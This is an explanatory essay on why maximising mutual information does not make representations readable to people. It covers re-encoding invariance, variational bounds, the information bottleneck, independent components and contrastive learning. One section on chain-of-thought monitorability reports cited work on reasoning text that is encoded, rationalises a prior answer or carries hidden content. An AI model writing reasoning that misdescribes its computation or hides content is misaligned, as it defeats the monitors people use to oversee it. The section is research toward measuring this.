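# Why maximising mutual information does not guarantee human-decodable representations

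## What is being maximised, and what would count as human-decodable?

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much, on average, seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Machine-learning researchers use it to analyse and train systems, and some have hoped that training with it would make artificial systems easier for people to understand. A system has a private state, the part of its internal state that people cannot observe directly, and it produces a message they can observe, such as movements, a signal or a written text. The proposal is to reward the system for high mutual information between the private state and the message, in the expectation that people will then be able to read the message. But this reward does not guarantee that they can, mostly because of what mutual information measures.

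*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) develops the proposal for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. One agent, Alice, has a goal that an observer, Bob, does not know. She is trained to maximise the ordinary task reward plus β times the mutual information between her goal and her actions. She learns to signal the goal if β is positive and to hide it if β is negative. The method's main attraction is that training requires no model of Bob or contact with him. The hope is that people will also find such agents easier to understand and predict. In two simple games, the training did help a second agent earn more reward, but that agent was also artificial. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that an observer with limited computational resources may fail to "decode"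 all the goal information that Alice makes available.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a language model for mutual information between its written reasoning and its output. They also prove that non-zero mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for that reasoning to help a monitor.

### Entropy, log loss and mutual information

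Suppose a hospital robot is about to drive to one of four rooms, each equally likely. Call the destination S. Its entropy, H(S), is the average of −log₂ p(s) over the possible destinations. Here that is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out the room. Now give the robot a light M that glows blue for the two rooms upstairs and white for the two downstairs. Whichever colour appears, two equally likely rooms remain. The conditional entropy H(S|M), the average uncertainty left after seeing the message, is therefore 1 bit. Mutual information is the difference:

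I(S;M) = H(S) − H(S|M) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

If each room had its own colour, H(S|M) would fall to zero and I(S;M) would rise to 2 bits. That is the maximum, because a message cannot remove more uncertainty than there was.

Forecasting S gives the same number. A decoder is a rule that turns a message into a probability distribution over S, and its log loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the value that occurred. Without the light, the best forecast is one quarter for each room, with a loss of 2 bits. With the light, it is one half for each remaining room, with a loss of 1 bit. The loss falls by 1 bit, which equals the mutual information. *On Experiments* (2025) derives the general result. Average log loss is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities, and that lowest value is the entropy, so seeing a message reduces the lowest average loss by exactly I(S;M).

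All of this assumes the best possible decoder, one that knows the joint distribution of S and M and has unlimited computing power. For the four-colour light, that means somebody who knows which colour stands for which room. The mutual information is 2 bits even if nobody in the corridor knows this.

### Processing a message cannot add information to it

Suppose someone computes a second message M′ from M alone, perhaps with some randomness thrown in. The data processing inequality states that

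I(S;M′) ≤ I(S;M).

The proof expands the information that M and M′ together carry about S in two ways: I(S;M) + I(S;M′|M) = I(S;M′) + I(S;M|M′). Once M is known, M′ adds no information about S, so I(S;M′|M) is zero. Since I(S;M|M′) cannot be negative, I(S;M′) ≤ I(S;M). *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) reasons in the other direction, starting from the requirement that processing never increase the predictive benefit of side information. It shows that, for targets with more than two possible values, mutual information is the only measure of benefit that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor.

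A translator, a summary or analysis software cannot add information about S to a message M without bringing in outside knowledge of S, and then it is no longer working from M alone. This requirement is sensible for a theory of communication but awkward for a theory of reading, because translation often makes a useless text useful. The benefit to a reader can rise while mutual information falls, or while mutual information stays the same, as it does under any invertible re-encoding.

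### From InfoMax to a trainable bound

Training networks to maximise mutual information goes back to 1988, when Linsker proposed in *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network* that each layer of a perceptual network should develop so that its output conveys as much information as possible about its input. He called this the infomax principle and also described it that year in a magazine article, *Self-Organization in a Perceptual Network*. He wanted to maximise information in the presence of noise and under constraints, such as limits on the range of connections within a layer and on the processing power of each cell.

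In Linsker's toy models, these constraints determine what the network represents. In one model, the inputs are bars that vary in position and angle. When interactions between output cells blur each response over a wide neighbourhood, the best map encodes only the bar's position. As Linsker narrows the neighbourhood, keeping the objective the same, the best map starts to encode the angle too. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) refer to these constraints when they call it folklore that maximising mutual information need not lead to useful representations. In Linsker's account, the recipient of the information is the next layer of cells, not a person.

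Computing the quantity is hard. It requires the true posterior p(s|m), the probability of each private state given the message, and nobody has that for a large network. Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, put a trainable decoder q(s|m) in its place. Two lines give the relation between the two:

I(S;M) = H(S) + E[log p(s|m)]

= H(S) + E[log q(s|m)] + E[KL(p(s|m) ‖ q(s|m))].

The second line only multiplies and divides by q inside the logarithm. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss that comes from forecasting with q when the truth is p. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Moving it to the other side gives the identity behind most of this work, which Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, write in an equivalent form:

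H(S) + E[log q(s|m)] = I(S;M) − E[KL(p(s|m) ‖ q(s|m))].

The left-hand side is the variational lower bound. It never exceeds the true mutual information, and it can be estimated from samples when H(S) is known. H(S) is the uncertainty about S before the message arrives. E[log q(s|m)] is the decoder's average log loss with the sign reversed, which Poole and colleagues read as negative reconstruction error. The KL term is how far the bound falls below the true mutual information because this decoder is used in place of the ideal one. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) proves the bound by the same step for use on reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training.

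The four-colour light shows how much human-decodability can vary while mutual information stays the same. The light's mutual information with the destination is 2 bits in every row below, and only the decoder changes.

| Decoder | Probability given to the right room | Lower bound (bits) | KL gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the colour code | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Has partly learned it | 0.7 | 1.49 | 0.51 |
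| Ignores the light | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| Has the wrong code, and trusts it | 0.1 | −1.32 | 3.32 |

A negative value means that the decoder would have predicted better by ignoring its input. Barber and Agakov got negative values in a telecommunications example and left a few of them off their plot.

Barber and Agakov's algorithm alternates between two steps. It holds the decoder fixed and adjusts the encoder to raise the bound, then holds the encoder fixed and picks the best decoder from a chosen class, and repeats until neither step helps. The decoder is therefore co-trained with the encoder, and neither step favours a code that people already know. In one experiment, they trained seven on-off units to encode 30 images of the digits 1 and 8, then reconstructed the images from the units' responses. A person can recognise the digits in the reconstructions, but the code itself is a pattern of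 seven firing rates. They could tell that unit 5 was related to the size of an eight's lower loop because they could compare the decoded pictures.

The choice of decoder class also affects the result. With a linear decoder and no noise, their method reduces to principal component analysis, a standard technique that keeps the directions in which data vary most. Poole and colleagues find that a good decoder is hard to build for rich data such as video. This is one reason many researchers use contrastive estimators, which only have to distinguish matched pairs from mismatched ones.

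Barber and Agakov take S to be data, so H(S) is fixed and raising the bound means improving the message or the decoder. A system's private state, however, depends on the system's parameters. If training can change that state, the system can gain mutual information by making it more varied, without reporting any given state more clearly.

### What would count as human-decodable

None of these formulas includes a human reader, so human-decodability needs its own definition. A representation is human-decodable if a specified kind of person, with specified prior knowledge, time and aids, can predict a specified target better with it than without it. The improvement can be measured with log loss, which makes human-decodability a matter of degree. For example, a porter who has memorised the robot's colours can tell its destination from the light at a glance, but a visitor needs a chart and time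 to consult it. If the target is the reason for the trip instead of the destination, the chart is of little help to either of them.

Work on language models has begun to specify the reader in this way. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, on two scales from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether a human with the same language abilities as the user can follow the text without external aid. Coverage measures whether a human with the user's expertise could reach the same output from the text without adding any non-trivial steps. The scales are independent, so a chain of thought in a language foreign to the user scores zero for legibility but can still get full marks for coverage if an expert who translates it finds every step.

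Five reasoning models averaged at least 97% on legibility across hard problems that they had solved, though the grader was itself a language model. The models date from 2025, and their scores are no reassurance about newer ones. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI acknowledged a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. They also describe an OpenAI report on misaligned agents that printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original reasoning, presumably because readers could not follow the original. The legibility scale rules out such aids. Davies and Bearman add that developers still define legibility differently.

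Legibility on this scale is also a weaker requirement than human-decodability. Emmons and colleagues count a text as legible if a person can follow it, even if it doesn't help them predict the model's output.

An alternative is to measure the information in the user's response to a signal. *LIMIT* (2023) trains an interface to raise the mutual information between something hidden from the user, such as which side a phone is on, and the action the user takes after seeing the signal. By the data processing inequality, this can be no greater than the information in the signal, and a signal that nobody understands scores zero. This is a much better objective for readability, but a person who always walked to the wrong side would produce just as much mutual information as one who always walked to the correct side.

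### Present, extractable and true

The claim that a message reveals a private state may mean that the message contains information about that state, that a person can extract this information, or that what the person extracts is true. People regularly offer evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

A representation can contain information that people cannot easily extract. *First Contact* (2022) gives the example of a keyboard whose keys are shuffled at random. The mutual information between keys and characters does not change, but the layout is probably less intuitive than QWERTY. In a related experiment, Emmons and colleagues rewrote legible chains of thought in Base64 and Rot13, two standard encodings that anyone who knows the rule can reverse, and also applied several harsher distortions. Legibility scores fell from near 100% to between 0 and 50%.

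Truth is harder to judge because it depends on the target. Suppose the robot always displays the name of a wrong room, chosen by a fixed rule. The mutual information is still 2 bits, and a visitor reads the message easily but is wrong about the destination every time. Scoring the visitor's forecasts against the real destination reveals the problem, whereas asking whether the visitor understood the sign does not.

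Scoring against the real value helps only if that value is the one people care about. A reader may predict a model's answer very well from its chain of thought even when the text misdescribes how the model reached it. Davies and Bearman distinguish several ways this happens: the model may write a justification for an answer it had already chosen, the text may support a computation that its words do not reflect, or the wording may carry hidden content. They therefore treat readability, faithfulness and usefulness to a monitor as separate conditions, each with its own measurement. Emmons and colleagues leave faithfulness out of their scales, arguing that nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to measure it directly. Engineers can record every activation in a network, but to check a chain of thought against those activations, they would also need an account of the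 reasoning the activations carry out, which the readable message was supposed to provide.

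## Why does re-encoding leave mutual information unchanged?

Shuffling the keys of a keyboard and rewriting a chain of thought in Base64 are both re-encodings. A re-encoding replaces a representation Z by T(Z), where T is invertible. Different values of Z always become different values of T(Z), so anyone who knows T can work back to Z exactly. Let Y be whatever the representation should reveal, such as the hospital robot's destination. For every Y and every invertible T,

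I(Y;T(Z)) = I(Y;Z).

### Two proofs

Written out as a single sum, the mutual information between two variables with separate values is

I(Y;Z) = Σ p(y,z) log₂ [p(y,z) / (p(y) p(z))].

The joint probabilities p(y,z) can be written as a table with a row for each value of Y and a column for each value of Z. Re-encoding renames the columns but does not change the numbers in them, the column totals p(z) or the row totals p(y). The mutual information sum contains only those numbers, not the names a reader depends on, so its terms are the same as before, perhaps in another order.

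The data processing inequality gives a second proof. T(Z) depends only on Z, so I(Y;T(Z)) ≤ I(Y;Z). But T⁻¹ recovers Z from T(Z), so Z also depends only on T(Z), and I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;T(Z)). The two quantities are therefore equal. The ideal decoder for T(Z) applies T⁻¹ and then makes the forecast it would have made from Z, so its log loss is the same however hard T⁻¹ is to find or compute.

Continuous representations, such as vectors of activations, have probability densities, and stretching a scale thins the density out. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, show that this effect cancels. Write z′ = T(z) for a smooth invertible map, and let J be the factor by which T⁻¹ changes a small volume around z′ (the absolute value of its Jacobian determinant). The new densities are

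p′(y,z′) = J p(y,z) and p′(z′) = J p(z).

Inside the logarithm, J appears once above the line and once below it, and drops out. One J remains outside the logarithm, and the change of variables dz = J dz′ absorbs it:

∫∫ J p(y,z) log₂ [J p(y,z) / (p(y) J p(z))] dy dz′ = ∫∫ p(y,z) log₂ [p(y,z) / (p(y) p(z))] dy dz.

*Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (2024) shows the same cancellation using differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of entropy. Re-encoding changes h(Z) and h(Z|Y) by the same amount, the average logarithm of the stretching factor, so their difference, the mutual information, does not change. For example, doubling every activation adds one bit per dimension to both. *Beyond Normal* (2023) proves the invariance for continuous one-to-one maps without using densities. It matches every division of the old values into finitely many cells with a division of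 the new values that gives the same mutual information.

### Counting the equivalent codes

If a representation Z has the highest possible mutual information with Y, so does every re-encoding of Z that the system can produce. Any score calculated from I(Y;Z) alone is the same for all representations that reach this maximum, so it cannot be used to distinguish the readable ones from the rest.

Many codes have the same mutual information, even in a small example. Suppose the robot has eight equally likely private states and a vocabulary of eight English words whose dictionary meanings match the states one to one. A code that gives each state its own word conveys log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the maximum. There are eight choices of word for the first state, seven for the second and so on, which makes 8! = 40,320 such codes, and only one of them uses every word with its dictionary meaning.

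| Words with their dictionary meaning | Number of codes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,833 | 36.8% |
| 1 | 14,832 | 36.8% |
| 2 | 7,420 | 18.4% |
| 3 | 2,464 | 6.1% |
| 4 to 6 | 770 | 1.9% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.002% |

The first row is 8! × (1 − 1/1! + 1/2! − … + 1/8!), which is very close to 8!/e. No code gets exactly seven words right, because the eighth word would then have only its own meaning left. A random code gets one word right on average, since each of the eight words has a one-in-eight chance. This average is the same for any vocabulary size, so with 1,000 states, nearly all of a random code's words would mislead a reader who trusted the dictionary.

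Training can amount to drawing a code at random. If the starting weights and the learning rule treat all eight words alike, then by symmetry each of the 40,320 codes is equally likely to result from a successful run. A model that has already learned English does not treat the words alike, and some architectures learn certain codes more easily than others. Any such preference comes from outside the objective, which is why Tschannen and colleagues ran experiments with encoders that are invertible throughout training.

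The inner layers of ordinary classifiers can also be re-encoded without changing mutual information. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, study networks that learn to classify inputs by minimising log loss. They split the avoidable part of the loss into a coding cost, which is the information about the category that the last inner layer has lost, and a decoding cost, which is the KL divergence between the network's predictions and the ideal decoder's. Maximising the mutual information between the category and the last inner layer minimises the coding cost, whatever the decoder does.

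As a result, a researcher who tries to reconstruct the features behind the layer's activity will find more than one answer. In Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's example, a series of images morphs in even steps from one category to another, and two different reconstructions fit the same network. One spaces the images evenly and has neurons that respond more sharply near the category boundary. The other spreads the images further apart near the boundary and has neurons that respond evenly.

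### What high mutual information does guarantee

High mutual information guarantees that a good decoder exists. Suppose a decoder sees the message m and names the likeliest state. It is right with probability max p(s|m). The entropy that remains after m is an average of −log₂ p(s|m), and no value in that average is below −log₂ max p(s|m). The success rate given m is therefore at least 2 to the power −H(S|M=m). Because 2^(−x) is a convex function, the bound survives averaging over messages:

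P(correct) ≥ 2^(−H(S|M)) = 2^(I(S;M) − H(S)).

For eight equally likely states, 3 bits of mutual information guarantee that some decoder is always right. With 2.5 bits, the best decoder is right at least 71% of the time, and with 2 bits at least half the time.

Fano's inequality limits success from the other side. For any decoder that guesses among n possible states and is wrong with probability Pₑ,

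H(S|M) ≤ h(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(n − 1),

where h(Pₑ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability Pₑ. After the guess, it takes at most h(Pₑ) bits on average to settle whether the guess was wrong. If it was, at most log₂(n − 1) further bits settle which of the other states was the true one. A message with 1 bit of information about eight equally likely states leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, and every decoder is then wrong at least 37% of the time. Low mutual information thus rules out reliable reading by anyone who has only the message, whereas high mutual information establishes only that some decoder succeeds.

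Neither bound shows who could run that decoder or how to find it. For the eight-word code, a short table is enough to run it. Finding it is harder. All eight words occur equally often under each of the 40,320 codes, so someone who sees only the messages can never tell the codes apart. They need examples that pair a word with the true state, but that state is private, so people cannot observe it directly. Sometimes they can learn it later, for instance by following the robot to its room. Otherwise somebody has to give them the table. Specifying one of the 40,320 codes takes about 15.3 bits, about five times what a single message conveys.

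### Where the invariance stops

Both proofs require T to be invertible and the decoder to receive T(Z) exactly. A map that sends several values of Z to one value reduces mutual information whenever the merged values imply different probabilities for Y. For example, replacing two synonyms with one word loses no information, but using one word for both "upstairs" and "downstairs" loses the information about which floor is meant. Maximising mutual information therefore discourages ambiguous codes, but it does not discourage codes that are merely strange.

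The invariance also fails when noise enters after the encoder, because T can then change the signal's size relative to the noise. If a Gaussian signal and independent Gaussian noise have the same variance, the signal and its noisy version have ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits of mutual information. Multiplying the signal by 10 before the noise enters is invertible, but it raises the mutual information to ½ log₂(1 + 100), about 3.3 bits.

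Noise can therefore make training prefer some codes to others. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal calculate this preference for a wide layer whose activity R locates each input in a feature space X with few dimensions. In one dimension, and with natural logarithms,

I(Y;R) ≈ I(Y;X) − ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx.

F_cat(x) measures how sensitive the category probabilities are to small changes in x, and it is large near category boundaries. F_code(x) measures how sensitive the layer's activity is to the same changes. The best code concentrates its sensitivity near the boundaries, where noise would most disrupt categorisation. This criterion concerns the code's geometry and does not depend on whether people know what the activity means.

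In the eight-word example, all 40,320 codes score the same even when noise on the line turns some words into others, as long as the pattern of errors is fixed. The robot sends each word one time in eight under every code, so the mutual information between the word sent and the word received is the same for every code. The word sent is a re-encoding of the state, so the state and the word received have that mutual information too.

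Finite precision acts like a lossy map. A re-encoding can squeeze two values so close together that a computer stores them as the same number, and no decoder can then separate them. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, give an example of how rounding could be useful. Two networks turn inputs from two equally likely classes into a continuous output, and each network's output determines the class perfectly. Rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 leaves the first network's output with 1 bit of information about the class and the second's with none. Rounding therefore favours the first network, but this preference weakens as the rounding gets finer. The preference comes from the threshold, a rule for reading the output that the designer fixes in advance.

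Without rounding or noise, mutual information can be infinite. Amjad and Geiger prove that it is infinite between a continuous input and the inner layers of a deterministic network, for almost every choice of weights and for several common activation functions (the functions that units apply to their inputs). Roughly, a real number has infinitely many digits, and such a network preserves infinitely many of them. If such a network turns a continuous private state into a continuous message, the mutual information between the two is infinite before any training, so training cannot increase it.

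An estimate from data will still be finite, but Amjad and Geiger argue that it mostly reflects the estimator and the data set. On a finite data set of distinct, equally weighted inputs, the mutual information is the logarithm of the number of inputs as long as the network gives each one a different representation. It changes only when inputs start or stop sharing a representation, so small adjustments to the weights usually don't affect it.

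### Penalising surplus information

An extra term in the objective might select the readable code where mutual information with the target cannot. One candidate is a compression penalty, in the hope that a representation with nothing superfluous in it will be simple. The information bottleneck method trains a representation L of an input X to minimise

I(X;L) − β I(Y;L),

so that L keeps information about the target Y and discards the rest of X, with β setting the trade-off. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) describes the ideal result as the simplest mapping of X that captures the information X has about Y.

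"Simplest" here means having the least mutual information with X. Both terms of the bottleneck objective are mutual informations with L, so re-encoding L changes neither. Amjad and Geiger illustrate the problem with inputs from four separate regions, two for each class. They construct two outputs. Thresholding the first at one half gives the class, while the second needs a more elaborate rule. Both outputs have the same mutual information with the input and with the class, so they score equally on the bottleneck objective.

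A compression penalty excludes some codes. If Y is the floor the robot is going to, the penalty favours messages that leave out the room. But a sign that consistently shows each floor as its own wrong number still scores as well as a truthful one. The penalty may also remove information a reader wants. If Y is the room, the reason for the trip is surplus information, even if it would help a person make sense of the rest of the message.

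Several teams had reported good classifiers from bottleneck training. Amjad and Geiger attribute these successes to the changes that made the training practical, namely added noise, a built-in decision rule or a substitute cost function. They suggest that it may be better to penalise representations directly for lacking desired properties, such as allowing a simple rule to extract the class. They define "simple" relative to the capabilities of whatever processes the representation, which would be a person if the representation is meant to be readable.

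### Requiring independent components

Another candidate is to require the components of a representation to be statistically independent, in the hope that each will match one factor people recognise, such as an object's position or colour. Gaussian variables are a simple counterexample. Suppose the robot's private state consists of its battery level b and the urgency of its errand u, which are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1 on a suitable scale. Instead of b and u, the message could report

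(b + u)/√2 and (b − u)/√2.

These are also independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, although each mixes battery level with urgency. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that any rotation preserves this distribution because the joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, which rotation doesn't change.

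If the mixing is linear and the factors are not Gaussian, independence identifies the factors up to their order and scale. Nonlinear mixing removes this guarantee. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted. One construction keeps an observed variable x₁ and replaces a second, x₂, with P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | x₁), its rank among the values that occur with that x₁. The rank is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable could count as an independent component if independence were the only criterion. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, describe another construction, which converts each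 factor to a Gaussian variable, rotates the result and converts it back.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove more generally that, for any density with two or more independent factors, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the distribution while making every new component depend on every old factor. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven image data sets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they could not pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that the theorem ignores structure in real data, and that this structure may favour the right solution in practice.

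Further assumptions can make the factors identifiable. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti review proofs for time series and for factors whose distributions vary suitably with another observed variable. Gresele and colleagues instead restrict the mixing function, requiring small changes in different factors to move the observations in perpendicular directions, so that one factor's influence is not tuned to another's. This restriction excludes a large class of counterexamples, and models trained with a penalty based on it recovered the factors better than models trained without the penalty.

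Independence may be the wrong requirement for human readers. Amjad and Geiger note that features people understand, such as the size and weight of an object, need not be independent. Even fully recovering independent factors would leave the naming problem unsolved. Gresele and colleagues aim to recover the factors only up to their order and an invertible function of each one, because independence cannot determine either. If the private state is a single factor with eight values, each of the 40,320 codes is an invertible function of it and would count as a correct recovery.

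## If mutual information says so little, why does maximising it often work?

Methods derived from mutual information have produced useful features for years. In contrastive learning, a network learns without labels by telling matched pairs of inputs, such as two parts of one photograph, from mismatched pairs. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced a training loss for this, InfoNCE, and observed that minimising it maximises a lower bound on mutual information. In *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018), Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues trained encoders to maximise the mutual information between an image and its representation. Their method outperformed several popular unsupervised methods and compared favourably with fully supervised networks on some classification tasks. More recently, *C$^2$MOE* (2026),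 a paper on recognising emotions from incomplete data, called maximising mutual information a key factor behind the success of contrastive learning.

Maximising mutual information often works even though mutual information is invariant under re-encoding. This is because researchers train on an estimate of it, and re-encoding can change the estimate.

### Scoring pairs with a critic

Split an image into two views, for example its top and bottom halves. One encoder turns the top half into a representation U, another turns the bottom half into V, and training raises an estimate of I(U;V). The estimate relies on a critic, a trainable function f(u,v) that should give high scores to matched pairs and low scores to mismatched ones. InfoNCE takes a batch of K matched pairs. For each vᵢ, the critic scores all K candidates for u, only one of which comes from the same image:

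I_NCE = E[(1/K) Σᵢ ln (e^f(uᵢ,vᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^f(uⱼ,vᵢ)))].

The fraction inside the logarithm is K times the probability that the critic's scores give the right candidate. The logarithm is 0 when that probability is 1/K, no better than guessing, and reaches its maximum of ln K when the probability is 1. InfoNCE therefore never exceeds ln K, however large the true mutual information is. For a batch of 128, the limit is about 4.85 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 7 bits.

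The other common estimator, NWJ, takes its name from Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan and has no such ceiling:

I_NWJ = E_matched[f(u,v)] − (1/e) E_mismatched[e^f(u,v)].

Poole and colleagues connect both estimators to the variational lower bound. Any critic implies a decoder,

q(u|v) = p(u) e^f(u,v) / Z(v),

where Z(v) makes the probabilities add up to one. Putting this decoder into Barber and Agakov's bound gives

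E[f(u,v)] − E[ln Z(v)] = I(U;V) − E[KL(p(u|v) ‖ q(u|v))].

Nobody can compute Z(v) exactly, so InfoNCE replaces it with an average over the batch, and NWJ replaces ln Z(v) with Z(v)/e, which is always at least as large. On the right-hand side, re-encoding U cannot change I(U;V), but it can change the KL term, which is the amount lost by using this critic instead of the ideal one. So an encoder can put what U and V share into a form that suits the critic, and this raises the estimate without adding mutual information.

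### An experiment with mutual information held constant

In 2019, Tschannen and colleagues tested whether this happens. They split each 784-pixel image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into a top and a bottom half. Their encoders were RealNVP networks, which are invertible whatever their weights. Each had 30 coupling layers. A coupling layer leaves part of its input unchanged and shifts the rest by an amount computed from the unchanged part, so subtracting that amount undoes the shift.

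I(U;V) therefore stayed equal to the mutual information between the two half-images throughout training. That quantity is finite, because neither half of a digit fully determines the other. If training had maximised the exact mutual information, every setting of the weights would have been optimal and the weights would never have changed.

Tschannen and colleagues trained the encoders to raise InfoNCE or NWJ, with batches of 128, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They used a bilinear critic, f(u,v) = uᵀWv, which multiplies each number in u by each number in v, weights each product by a trainable entry of W, and adds up the results. They tested the features by training a linear classifier to identify the digit from the top half's representation. A linear classifier trained on the top half's raw pixels is right about 85% of the time, and small nonlinear networks trained with labels reach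 about 94%.

The estimated mutual information and the linear classifier's accuracy both rose during training, although the true mutual information could not. The improvement must have come from something else in the set-up, such as the estimator, the critic or the encoder's architecture.

They also produced the opposite result with the same invertible architecture, using no estimator and training the encoder against a linear classifier. The classifier learned to identify the digit, while the encoder learned to make the classifier's predictions uniform over the ten digits. The encoder started close to the identity map, so its features were initially about as good as raw pixels. As training went on, a separately trained linear classifier did significantly worse on them, even though the encoder had the maximum possible mutual information throughout.

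Tschannen and colleagues add a thought experiment with lossless compression. A PNG file contains all the information in the original image, so replacing both halves of an image with their compressed bit streams also keeps mutual information at its maximum. A linear classifier would probably do worse on those bits than on the pixels.

In another experiment, the encoder was free to discard information. The team added the same random noise to both halves, so an encoder that maximised mutual information would have to preserve this shared noise. The network started close to the identity map, which does preserve it. As the estimated mutual information and the accuracy rose, the encoder became steadily harder to invert because it was shrinking much of the noise. It may still have been invertible in principle, so the true mutual information need not have fallen. But the features improved as training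 moved away from a starting point that was already optimal for mutual information.

### Why a weak critic can help

A small example shows how a critic can favour one code over another. Two cameras watch the hospital robot, and each outputs two numbers, s and r. The first, s, is +1 if the robot is upstairs and −1 if it is downstairs. The second, r, is +1 or −1 at random, independently for each camera. The cameras' outputs share one bit, the floor. Suppose we re-encode each output from (s, r) to (sr, r). This loses no information, because multiplying the two new numbers gives back s.

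With the original code, a bilinear critic can put all its weight on the product of the two cameras' s values. This product is +1 for every matched pair and −1 for half of the mismatched ones, so with a large weight and a large batch, InfoNCE approaches the full bit. With the new code, the critic receives sr and r from one camera and sr′ and r′ from the other. Each of the four products it can form averages zero over both matched and mismatched pairs. By Jensen's inequality, InfoNCE then cannot exceed zero, whatever the weights.

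A linear classifier has much the same limitation as the bilinear critic. It can read the floor directly from the original code, but it cannot classify all four combinations of sr and r correctly. A critic with a hidden layer could learn to multiply the numbers within each camera's output. It could then do equally well with both codes, so training with it would do little to steer the encoder towards the one that suits a linear classifier. *Integrating Contrastive Learning with Dynamic Models for Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2022) describes the same effect, noting that InfoNCE with a bilinear critic favours representations that predict each other linearly, although mutual information does not require linearity.

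Tschannen and colleagues found this pattern when they compared critics, this time with ordinary encoders that output 100 numbers. They used a bilinear critic and two others, separable and joint, with about 40,000 parameters each. The separable critic passes u and v through separate small networks and takes the inner product of the results, while the joint critic feeds both into a single network. With NWJ, the joint critic reached the highest estimate, but its features barely beat raw pixels. Features from the other two critics clearly beat raw pixels, and the bilinear critic gave the best features even though its estimate was the lowest. InfoNCE came close to its ceiling with all three critics, so its value could not be used to predict which features would be best.

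These encoders could lose information, so the joint critic's higher estimate might reflect a tighter bound, more mutual information or both, but the features were no better.

The encoder's architecture mattered too. Tschannen and colleagues trained convolutional and fully connected networks of similar size until the estimated lower bound on mutual information reached 2 or 4 nats. At the same estimate, the convolutional networks had clearly better features, even though both kinds reach about 94% accuracy when trained with labels. This experiment is less decisive than the one with invertible encoders, because two encoders with the same lower bound may still differ in true mutual information. Hjelm and colleagues, who presented their method as mutual information maximisation, had also found that "structure matters". Their features improved significantly when the objective took into account which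 parts of an image lie close together.

### An explanation from metric learning

If mutual information does not explain the good features, something else must. Tschannen and colleagues suggest metric learning, in which a network learns to place similar inputs close together and dissimilar ones far apart. They rewrite InfoNCE as

I_NCE = ln K − E[(1/K) Σᵢ ln (1 + Σ_{j≠i} e^(f(uⱼ,vᵢ) − f(uᵢ,vᵢ)))].

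The estimate rises when the matched pair's score increases relative to the mismatched scores. With one encoder for both views and an inner product as the critic, the estimate is the same as a known metric learning loss, apart from its sign and constants. An inner product is a poor critic for estimating mutual information, because it usually leaves the bound loose, but it is a natural measure of similarity.

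Metric learning also better explains how the choice of mismatched examples affects the features. InfoNCE is guaranteed to be a lower bound on mutual information only if the pairs in a batch are drawn independently. Researchers often break this rule, for instance by taking mismatched patches from the same image, and Tschannen and colleagues show that the estimate can then exceed the true mutual information. Yet in earlier work on speech, mismatched examples from the same speaker produced better features than independently drawn ones. This is hard to explain if the features are good because the bound is good, but it makes sense if the aim is to learn fine distinctions, since the model can no longer find the match by recognising the speaker's voice.

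*Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) reports that contrastive methods generally improve as K grows, and that SimCLR, a method for images, did best at K = 4,096. This finding could support either mutual information or metric learning as the explanation. A larger K raises InfoNCE's ceiling and allows a tighter bound, but it also gives the network more wrong candidates to reject, which should help metric learning. Tschannen and colleagues also cite an exception to the pattern, work by Arora and others in which adding mismatched examples made the features worse.

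### Would a better estimate give better features?

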